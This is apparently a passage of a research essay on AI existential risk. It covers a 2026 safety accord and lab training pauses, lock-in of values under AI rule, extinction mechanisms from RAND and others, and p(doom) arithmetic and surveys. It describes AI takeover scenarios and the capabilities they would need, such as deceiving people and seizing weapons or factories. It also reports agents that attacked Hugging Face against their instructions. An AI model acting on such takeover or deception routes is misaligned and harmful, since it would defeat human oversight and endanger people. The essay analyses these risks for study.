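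The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), though Trump called it "morally binding." It also leaves out the rest of the industry. In the race model, an unenforced promise changes nothing by itself, because each team still gains by cutting safety if the others keep theirs. The promise could help by making violations visible, and an auditor's report to the board would at least reveal them within the company.

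At a meeting on 3 December, the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for hiring the outside auditor and forming the internal team, and 31 January 2027 for having minimum standards for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet the second deadline, the standards will apply a little over six months after the Hugging Face attack. If AI capability doubled every 4 months, AI would by then be about three times as capable as in July. This lag is much shorter than 24 months, but it is for a voluntary standard, not a law.

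Other parts of the government have started on firmer measures. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of several AI companies. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", whose recommendations are due in 120 days, on about 1 February 2027. Its head, Jay Clayton, said the group was considering whether to make developers report incidents. He added that the government should stay informed without "holding people back" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Mandatory reports would shorten one part of the delay by helping officials notice problems sooner, but they would not slow the race.

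Amodei wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and leaves states free to go further. He proposes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. American states have so far led the regulation of AI, and officials in Washington are still arguing over whether federal rules should override state ones. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety as a reason to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, but it makes even useful proposals from leading developers harder to pass.

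The public has begun to organise, much as Jedlička expected. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) announced the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. The signatories of the July letter wanted governments to have the means to carry out such an agreement, but by December governments had a plan for audits and an incident hotline between the United States and China, neither of which can set the pace of development.

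### Did rivals follow?

The pauses held back OpenAI and Anthropic for between 11 days and at least six weeks, but never both at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI stopped training. OpenAI had resumed training on 1 October, before Anthropic held back its own training run in November, and it responded to Anthropic's announcement with a proposal rather than a delay.

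Staggered pauses do little to slow frontier AI development. If two companies are level and one stops for six weeks, the other will have the most capable AI at the end of that time, and it will be as capable as it would have been without the pause. The companies may later switch roles, with the same result. Each company gives something up, as both have acknowledged, but governments gain almost no time. A pause can still make the company that takes it safer, which matters a great deal if the next accident would have happened there.

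This supports the race model only in part. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams give up all safety only if skill counts for almost nothing, so a modest precaution is consistent with it. Anthropic's delay is harder to reconcile with the model, because the company gave up time in a close race without an incident forcing it to. Perhaps caution is less of a disadvantage than the model assumes, or Anthropic's leaders fear a disaster more than losing. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered in June to slow down only if every rival did the same. By November it had dropped that condition, although it kept the right to decide when the delay would end.

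The evidence that correction fails is weaker. In every case so far, people could switch the systems off, and the companies had a clear interest in repairing faults that embarrassed them. These cases show that correction works for small failures. It would be much harder if a system concealed its faults or earned most of a company's revenue.

Much depends on what rivals can learn about each other. In the race model, knowledge of capabilities usually raises the danger, but an agreement to slow down requires knowledge of precautions. OpenAI says it does not know whether other developers maintain standards comparable to its own. Embedded evaluators could supply that knowledge without revealing how capable a rival's next model is, and Anthropic has begun working with some. In January, Anthropic must decide whether its security is good enough to start training, and it has said it will extend the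 delay if not.

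## Would the loss of control be permanent, and would it end in extinction?

If correction failed and people lost control of their future, it would still be uncertain whether they could ever regain it and whether they would survive. Public debate tends to merge these questions. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate the odds of "doom" from AI mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Either permanent loss of control or extinction could happen without the other. People could live for a million years without regaining control, or they could die in a war with AI systems that broke down soon afterwards.

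### The case for permanence

No government has lasted forever, partly because rulers die, their successors want different things and their subordinates disobey. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can, would make it possible to remove these causes of change. They claim that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, which would make them persistent states.

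The values first have to survive as information. Later readers of a written constitution have to argue about what it means, but an institution could store an entire AI model that understands the constitution and ask it about new cases. Digital copies need not decay, because a computer can compare them and correct any differences. Suppose that each bit of a copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between yearly checks, independently of the other copies. With three copies and a majority vote, a bit goes wrong only if it flips in at least two copies between checks. The chance of that is about 3 in a trillion per year. With seven copies, a model of 16 trillion bits would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of acquiring a single wrong bit in a million years.

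The institution also needs staff who stay committed to its values. AI systems could do every job its survival depended on. They would not age, and their supervisors could test them in simulated emergencies. An AI's values might still change as it learns from experience, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest using a fresh copy of the original AI for important decisions, resetting the systems that do routine work, and letting differently informed copies debate or vote.

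Finally, the institution must withstand its enemies and natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues consider one with unchallenged military and economic power. It could keep copies of everything it needed across the Earth and, later, on other planets. Natural disasters that threaten civilisation are rare, and the main danger from them would be dust filling the sky for a few years. An institution could survive that if its energy did not come from sunlight. It would also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, a rival institution or a colony beyond its reach. The remaining threats would be a more powerful alien civilisation, the exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that affected the whole universe.

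These claims are about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues assume that someone has worked out how to align AGI, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Under those assumptions, they think it more likely than not that the institution could eliminate almost all drift from within.

MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing that events in the present generation's lifetime are reasonably likely to shape civilisation for as long as it lasts. He finds the term "lock-in" awkward because it suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas the rulers he worries about could change society at any time but would not. Some people object that history has always been in flux. He replies that this doesn't rule out a lasting outcome, since a roulette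 ball also moves unpredictably before it settles into a slot.

Death has been the main check on bad rulers, and technology might remove that check. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and filling the government, police and army with copies of it. Rulers might also create a population of AI systems built to love the regime. The regime would not need to spy on them, because they would never rebel. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could enforce agreements forever, even if both sides came to regret them.

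Rulers would not need all of this technology at the start. In MacAskill's example, a world government that can probably stay in power for 10 years uses that time to secure another 20, then uses those to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of losing power shrinks fast enough from one period to the next. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of falling in the first period. If that chance halves in each later period, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If it stays at 10% per period, the government has a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and is certain to fall eventually.

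### What could end AI rule

Finnveden and colleagues mostly have in mind people who align AI with their own values and keep it aligned. A misaligned AI in power would also have to keep its successors aligned with its own goals. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that an AI ruler's software would probably keep improving, or that the AI would build a more powerful replacement, so an AI that was friendly when it took over might not stay friendly. Unfriendly goals could change in the same way. Anyone who thinks alignment is too hard for people therefore has some reason to expect that the first AI rulers would struggle with it too. They could avoid the problem by copying themselves unchanged, but would then risk falling behind rivals willing to upgrade.

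Goals might also drift without an upgrade. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes "intrinsification", in which an agent comes to want something for its own sake that it once wanted only as a means, much as a person who needs money to buy things may come to love money. This could happen to AI systems that keep learning after their training. Small errors can also add up. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds, in mathematical models of agents that can rewrite themselves, that values can drift even if the error at every step is limited. As a hypothetical example, if each generation of AI kept 99.9% of its predecessor's values, only 37% would be left after 1,000 generations.

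An institution can stop errors from adding up by comparing each generation with the stored original instead of with its predecessor. But someone has to tell the original about a world it has never seen, and a misleading briefing could produce a wrong answer. Copies of one model would also share any flaw in its reasoning, so an argument that fooled one might fool them all, even if many copies voted. Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme remedy of forbidding the kinds of thinking that lead to new values, or halting technological progress altogether. An institution that halted progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable.

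Even if AI systems' goals drift, people would have little hope of regaining control. Permanent disempowerment requires only that people never return to power, not that AI systems keep the same goals. AI systems could change their values completely every century and still rule, just as humanity has changed its values many times without giving power to chimpanzees. Drift would help people only if it led to AI systems whose goals included restoring human control. Permanent disempowerment is therefore easier to argue for than the lock-in of any particular set of values.

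Conflict among AI systems might offer people a better chance. A losing side could offer them power in return for help, if they could still provide any. But the AI systems might not go to war. MacAskill describes "defence-dominance", in which holding territory is much easier than conquering it, and suggests that it could last indefinitely between star systems. Several AI powers could then keep their territory forever, with none ruling the others or needing people as allies.

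People might still have labour to offer. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, writing in the magazine Noema in 2023, point out that AI systems cannot maintain themselves. People mine the metals, ship the parts, build the power stations and chip factories, and lay the cables. Until machines did all of this, AI systems that got rid of people would destroy what keeps them running. Richards and colleagues expect these supply chains to take a long time to automate, because robotics advances more slowly than software, and they expect people to have a chance to intervene at each major step. If so, people could lose control well before the loss became permanent, since they could still stop work.

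However, an economy can depend on people who have no power. Slave owners depended on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive but not to free them. Dependence protects people from extinction, as in Lo and Zhao's model, much better than from disempowerment. That dependence could also end faster than Richards and colleagues expect. According to a paper on robotics from RAND, an American research institute, millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

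### Why AI systems might kill everyone

Losing control to AI systems would not by itself kill anyone. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, so it also has to explain why AI systems in power would leave nobody alive.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) sets out the usual reasoning. Instrumental convergence suggests that an agent with an imperfect goal and no other constraint has a reason to gather resources, and it can use almost anything around it as a resource. If it gathers enough, it destroys the environment that people need to survive. People might object long before the damage became deadly, which could give the agent a reason to kill them first.

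The argument's two motives would matter at different times. People are most dangerous to AI systems during a takeover and shortly afterwards, while they can still fight back. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that weaker AI systems might kill more people than stronger ones, because they would find it harder to ensure victory. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people.

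Once people were no longer a threat to AI systems, the main danger would be industrial growth. Systems expanding as fast as they could might boil the oceans or dismantle the planet for materials. People could also die of neglect if AI systems had taken over farming, medicine and water supply, and nobody with power saw a reason to keep those services running.

### What it would cost to keep people alive

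Greenblatt still thinks that most takeovers would not end in extinction, because AI systems would give up so little by sparing people. Working around people would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the systems would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use, since most of those lie beyond Earth. An AI with even a very slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore do so, though perhaps by housing them in a shelter on a ruined planet.

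AI systems might have such a wish because some concern for people survived their training. They might also expect a reward from someone else who cared, such as an alien civilisation they met later. Greenblatt lists cases in which a slight wish would not be enough. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to it. Several AI systems might be competing so hard that none could leave people their land without falling behind. Or an AI might never act on the wish, just as human organisations seldom attend to tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

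He roughly estimates an 85% chance that AI systems in control would have at least a slight motive to spare people, and a 20% chance that such a motive would fail for reasons like these. That leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger concern and slower growth, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at about 15%. An active wish to kill people adds about four percentage points, and the takeover itself adds about another four. His total estimate is a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years of a takeover, and he expects about half of all living people to die.

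Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. In a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, another participant also puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50% than 99%. But both estimates are guesses by people who know the same arguments, so their agreement adds little evidence.

One reader of Redwood Research's post accepts the argument's structure but gives no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care about people even slightly. He thinks a superintelligence would care about people for their own sake only if alignment had gone very well, in which case there would have been no takeover. An AI with a distorted version of such concern might be satisfied with crude simulations of people praising its work. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 12.5% lowers the chance that AI systems care slightly, and that this is enough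 to spare people, from about 70% to 10%. Most takeovers would then probably kill nearly everyone. Greenblatt's estimate of 25% therefore depends heavily on how likely training is to leave AI systems with some concern for people.

Today's AI systems provide a little evidence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expressed ethical concerns that rarely limited what they did, as one would expect if a weak motive were competing with a strong one. Greenblatt's argument requires the weak motive to prevail only when acting on it requires giving up almost nothing. It is unknown whether any such motive would last through the training of far more capable successors.

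### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

An AI with a motive to cause human extinction would also need the means. In 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they set out to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or changes to the climate, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

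The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Even an attack designed to maximize ash would produce less than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team found disease harder to dismiss. A pandemic that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and the team thought that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. It judged that an engineered pandemic could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, so an AI would also have to find and kill the survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely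 extinction risk and could not rule it out.

Ordinary climate change would not kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute to such a plan.

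The team concluded that an AI would need four things in order to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they helped it and did not notice the plan
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

At present, the plan would fail because of the last of these, since the power stations and data centres that AI runs on would almost certainly shut down if most people died. According to the report, methods could also work in combination, and a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. An AI might therefore not have to kill everyone itself to cause extinction.

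The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that conquerors seldom win by killing everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that had gained control of the world in a similar way could later cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

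This objection is strong because the obstacles RAND describes mostly depend on a population that still governs itself. Only free people can monitor factories, close their borders or retreat to remote places when they see a pandemic coming. But the Dutch regained their country five years later because their allies were still fighting. A world that had surrendered to AI would have no undefeated allies, so the Dutch comparison shows how few deaths a takeover might need but not how long it would last.

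### Extinction without intent

According to RAND's report, extinction is not plausible in any of its three scenarios unless an actor intends it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch and University of Toronto mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes how it could happen without anyone intending it. They define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans, and call it unintentional if nobody intended to kill. Otherwise, they classify it by who had the intention: states, other institutions, individuals or AI itself. A case that fits several categories goes into the first one listed.

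In their unintentional scenario, robots gain legal rights, join the workforce as independent workers, and soon far outnumber people as producers, customers and voters. Solar panels and machines earn more than crops, so they replace farms in one region after another. In some places, pollution that poisons people but not machines gets worse. People protest but have no economic or political power. The robots kill those who turn to violence, and most of the others starve within a few years. The robots intend some of these deaths, but nobody sets out to destroy humanity.

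In other cases, an attack meant to kill some people ends up killing nearly everyone. In the scenario about states, governments program fleets of drones to strike back automatically when an enemy crosses a line. Each strike crosses another line and triggers a larger response, and the drones keep fighting as the people who sent them die. Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional because it began with an intent to kill.

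Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish deliberate misuse, which requires a person with harmful aims, from misalignment, carelessness and competition between companies, which do not.

The spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and may have helped to cause the loss of three-quarters of all species. Richards and colleagues use this example to show that intelligence does not decide which species survives, since many of the victims were probably more intelligent than plants. It also shows that one form of life can destroy others without hunting them or intending any harm, merely by changing the conditions in which they live.

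RAND's conclusion and Critch and Tsimerman's scenario are compatible because they concern different stages. While people still have power, they will respond to anything that is killing them, so an attacker has to plan around their response. After they lose power, the same harm can continue unopposed without a plan.

The unintentional scenario is least convincing as an account of how the last few survivors would die. Critch and Tsimerman's definition allows some people to live, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. For everyone to starve, machines would have to take or poison almost all the usable land on Earth, with no government, owner or AI willing to set aside the little that a small population needs. Fierce competition makes this more plausible, since any AI that left land unused would be at a disadvantage. Conflict among AI systems could therefore make their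 rule less stable and extinction more likely.

### Which mechanisms lead to which ending

Sienicki and Sienicki define a catastrophe as recoverable if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of civilisation for a viable future, and have or can regain real influence over it. Some mechanisms in this debate come closer than others to ruling out recovery.

| Mechanism | Hostile intent needed? | Outcome it supports | What extinction would also require |
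|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No, escalation could be automatic | Disaster, probably recoverable | Something else that kills the survivors |
| Pandemic | Yes, for extinction | Disaster, probably recoverable | A campaign against isolated communities |
| Release of extremely potent greenhouse gases | Yes | Extinction | Secrecy until it is too late to stop |
| AI rule that depends on human labour | No | Loss of control that people might reverse | Full automation and a reason for people to die |
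| AI rule that maintains and defends itself | No | Permanent disempowerment | A reason to kill people or stop supporting them |
| Industrial growth by AI systems that do not need people | No | Extinction | No AI willing and able to spare a small population |

Permanent disempowerment requires fewer assumptions than extinction. The machines would have to be able to run the whole economy and defend it, but they would not have to want anyone dead, and their goals would not have to stay fixed. The argument that disempowerment would last millions of years is plausible, though it relies on technology that does not exist. Nobody can rule out that some later AI would choose to give power back, so it is too strong to say that humans would never regain it.

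Disempowerment could lead to extinction even if AI rulers protected people at first. If they had a 0.01% chance each year of stopping, and everyone then died, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years. Goal drift could raise that risk, because although it might lead an AI to return power to people, it could also remove the slight concern that had kept them alive.

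## How likely is the whole chain?

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction assumes that AI systems have already taken over. To get the chance of the whole chain, which people in the debate call p(doom), you have to estimate how likely each earlier step is and combine the numbers. The arithmetic is simple, but the way you set it up can make the answer several times higher or lower.

### Four ways to survive

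In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to go right for humanity to survive. Most writers instead list steps towards disaster, which lets a sceptic dismiss any one of them as speculative. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could fail in two ways, which gives four "survival stories".

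1. Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
3. Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
4. Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a reason.

The calculation covers the next few thousand years. "Destroy" means extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, or a loss of autonomy so deep that people can no longer make meaningful choices. If AI systems held political power but let people run their private lives, the calculation would count that as survival, even if people could never end AI rule and were therefore permanently disempowered.

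Cappelen and colleagues find difficulties in every survival story. They doubt that a technical plateau would save humanity, because AI may help to improve AI and because extinction may not require superintelligence. Millions of systems with roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. Some critics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that good training data will run out. Such obstacles could delay AI for decades, but a plateau would have to last for millennia to keep humanity safe.

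A ban would have to last as long, and competition would tempt companies and governments to break it. An accident might persuade them to agree to one, but a small one may convince nobody, and a large one may never happen. The accident would also have to be clearly the AI's fault and hard to prevent by adjusting the system. The incidents of 2026 did not meet that condition, because OpenAI could find flaws, fix them and resume training.

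This leads Cappelen and colleagues to consider that safety work could make extinction more likely by preventing accidents that would prompt a ban. In their example, a safety tool stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the tool and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing one saves lives and may barely affect the chance of a ban.

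The alignment story does not require AI to be kind. An AI that cared only about mathematics could ignore people, though instrumental convergence could still bring it into conflict with them. Companies would also have little use for an indifferent AI, so if one left Earth without harming anyone, its developers would build another that stayed and worked for them.

Oversight has to work for thousands of years across many systems, so even a small yearly chance of a fatal failure would add up. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect periods when a new capability arrives before anyone can control it. Success would also be dangerous, because developers who felt safe would build something more powerful.

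### The arithmetic

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Let F₁ to F₄ be the four failures, in the order of the list. Then

P(destruction) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₁, F₂) × P(F₄ | F₁, F₂, F₃)

where the bar means "given that". Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each biased in its own way. Humanity survives at the first head and dies if all four land tails.

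If each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance of failing, the chance of destruction is about 66%. The table shows how likely five imaginary people think each story is to succeed if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
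|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The pessimist and the strong optimist differ only ninefold about each story, but their chances of destruction differ 6,561-fold.

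Cappelen and colleagues claim only that the chance is "at least 5%". They point out that someone who is 80% sure of a plateau of either kind still leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total below 5%, that person must be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then succeed.

The difficulties that Cappelen and colleagues list do make 90% confidence in every story look unreasonable. But giving each story a 60% chance is enough to bring the total down to 2.6%, which is below 5%. They would have to show that 60% is also too high, and a list of difficulties does not establish this.

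### Too many steps

Anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. A commuter who divides her journey into ten steps and gives each a 90% chance will calculate that she has a 35% chance of reaching work, though she gets there nearly every day. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a 99% chance, and they forget to estimate each step's probability given that the earlier ones have happened.

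It is easy to make the same mistake with the five-premise argument for an extinction attractor. Someone who gives every premise 50% and multiplies them gets about 3%. But the third premise concerns a world in which AI has already sped up its own development and people have lost control of important decisions, and correction is more likely to fail there than today. Suppose acceleration has a 50% chance and, assuming the earlier steps have happened, loss of control has a 70% chance, failed correction 80% and persistence 90%. The chance of permanent disempowerment by this route is then about 25%.

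Barriers can also fail together because their failures share a cause. Suppose that surviving advanced AI is either a hard problem, so that each of the four barriers has a 90% chance of failing, or an easy one, so that each has a 10% chance, and that the two cases seem equally likely. Each barrier then has a 50% chance of failing, but the chance that all four fail is the average of 66% and 0.01%, or about 33%. This is about five times the 6.25% that comes from multiplying the four 50% chances together. Once the first barrier has failed, the problem is probably hard, so the chance that the second fails rises to 82%.

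Multiplying probabilities can also make survival look hopeless. If humanity had to get ten things right to survive, with an independent 90% chance at each, its chance of survival would be about 35%. The argument against oversight is similar, because it relies on failures in different systems and centuries being somewhat independent. If one sound design protected all of these systems, a thousand years of success might depend only on getting that design right.

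### Several routes to the same end

The 25% in the example leaves out every future in which people lose control without any acceleration. Suppose takeover, erosion and selection each have a 10% chance of ending in permanent disempowerment. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Completely refuting the takeover scenario would reduce that only to 19%.

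The opposite mistake is to count one danger three times. All three routes become more likely if AI greatly surpasses people, so they may tend to occur together. If they always did, the total probability would be 10%, and describing a fourth route of the same kind would not raise it.

The four survival stories can also leave out a route to catastrophe. A technical plateau rules out any single system powerful enough to destroy humanity, but research could stall at a level where the accumulative catastrophe Kasirzadeh describes is still possible.

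An attractor changes the calculation because the routes then share their last steps. Suppose each of three independent routes has a 20% chance of causing a serious loss of control. The chance of at least one such loss is 49%. If people recover from three losses in four, the chance of a permanent loss is about 12%. If the loss leads into an attractor that people escape only one time in ten, that chance rises to 44%. Someone who thought there was a 25% chance that such an attractor exists would put the overall chance of a permanent loss at about 20%.

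Routes can also be dangerous in combination even if none is dangerous alone. In the toy model of human influence, suppose that influence starts at 1 and the threshold for recovery is 0.5. Three developments, such as automated work, automated policing and automated media, would each reduce influence by 0.3. Society would recover from any one of them, but two in quick succession would leave influence at 0.4, and it would then fall toward zero. If each development has an independent 20% chance of happening in the same short period, the chance of at least two is about 10%, a risk that assessing them one at a time would miss.

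But in the same model, a society well above the threshold would withstand many shocks that appear as disasters in a simple list of routes. Convergence therefore raises the estimate only if civilisation is close enough to the threshold for ordinary losses to push it below, and nobody has measured where the threshold is.

### What researchers and forecasters answered

Individual estimates of extinction risk seldom describe the same event. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from people who have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction at more than 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated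 slowdown. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because their time frames and conditions differ.

News reports can make these estimates even less clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate correctly in the article, but its summary gives the period as "this decade" instead of the next ten years, which shortens it by more than half. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put his estimate at 10–20%, but according to Axios he also calls such numbers "a wild guess".

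Public statements are also a poor sample. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. Palisade says the group is not representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and that mainly people with something to say agreed to take part.

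Surveys cover more people and ask them all the same question. AI Impacts, a research group whose surveys Katja Grace leads, ran the latest large one. It collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an older figure from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and a newer study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that asked about smaller disasters.

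| Survey | Asked | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" from AI | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| MIT | Late 2025 | By 2030, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

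The MIT figures include outcomes far milder than extinction, so they are less alarming than their early date may make them look. A hundred-billion-dollar loss would count, though its effects would hardly be noticeable a thousand years later. The AI Impacts question is much closer to the endpoint of the five-premise argument, but it combines extinction with disempowerment. If all the danger came from takeovers, and a takeover had a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, an answer of 10% would imply about a 2.5% chance of extinction.

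AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Pooling three versions of the extinction question gave almost the same mean, 18.2%. In the pooled answers, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

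Other answers in the survey changed a great deal with the wording. Researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. These estimates are hard to reconcile, so the researchers' probabilities for an event as unfamiliar as extinction deserve caution.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how an earlier round of the survey framed the extinction question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey's methods are. Framing probably affects which dangers come to mind. Portfolio notes that in a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. The two results are compatible, since a person can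 give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something more likely.

The 2024 answers also predate the Hugging Face attack and the pauses that followed. In that survey, 34% of researchers wanted faster development and 34% wanted slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions, and support for slowing down doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is.

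*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' median. This match adds no independent evidence, since it probably arose because the models learned from text that includes such surveys.

### Why debate changed so little

The 3% from the 2022 tournament was the median among AI experts. The superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, put the chance of extinction from AI at about 0.4%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, but the gap barely narrowed.

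One reason is that forecasters get almost no feedback. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10%, another puts it at 0.4%, and a neutral observer finds them equally credible. The first has given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.6%. If humanity survives to 2100, the observer should raise the second forecaster's credibility from 50% to 99.6 / (99.6 + 90), or about 52.5%, so three-quarters of a century of survival would hardly settle the argument. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two also helps little, because nobody knows whether the skill carries over to long-range forecasts.

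The two sides may also start from different evidence, in which case they can understand each other perfectly and still disagree. A forecaster who starts with how rarely predicted catastrophes happen expects to hear persuasive arguments for doom whether or not it is coming, because people have always made them, so one more good argument changes the forecaster's estimate little. An expert who starts with how AI systems work may consider past failed prophecies irrelevant to an unprecedented technology.

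New facts help only if the sides agree beforehand on what those facts would mean. Koçak and colleagues found that the sides seldom disagreed about present facts. The Hugging Face attack is evidence both that agents ignore their instructions and that people can still switch them off. A more useful test would be a question that the sides answer differently and that will be settled soon, such as whether repaired safeguards will hold against the next generation of models.

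The MIT study shows that experts can still disagree widely after structured discussion, even about nearer dangers. The 272 participants could read their peers' reasoning over three rounds, and each then chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If participants had chosen at random, each risk would have appeared on about 12.5% of the lists.

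### The silent sky

Some people look for evidence beyond Earth, where astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations even though the galaxy has had billions of years to produce them. The "Great Filter" is whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads among the stars. It might lie in humanity's past, for example if life almost never begins, or in the future of every society like ours.

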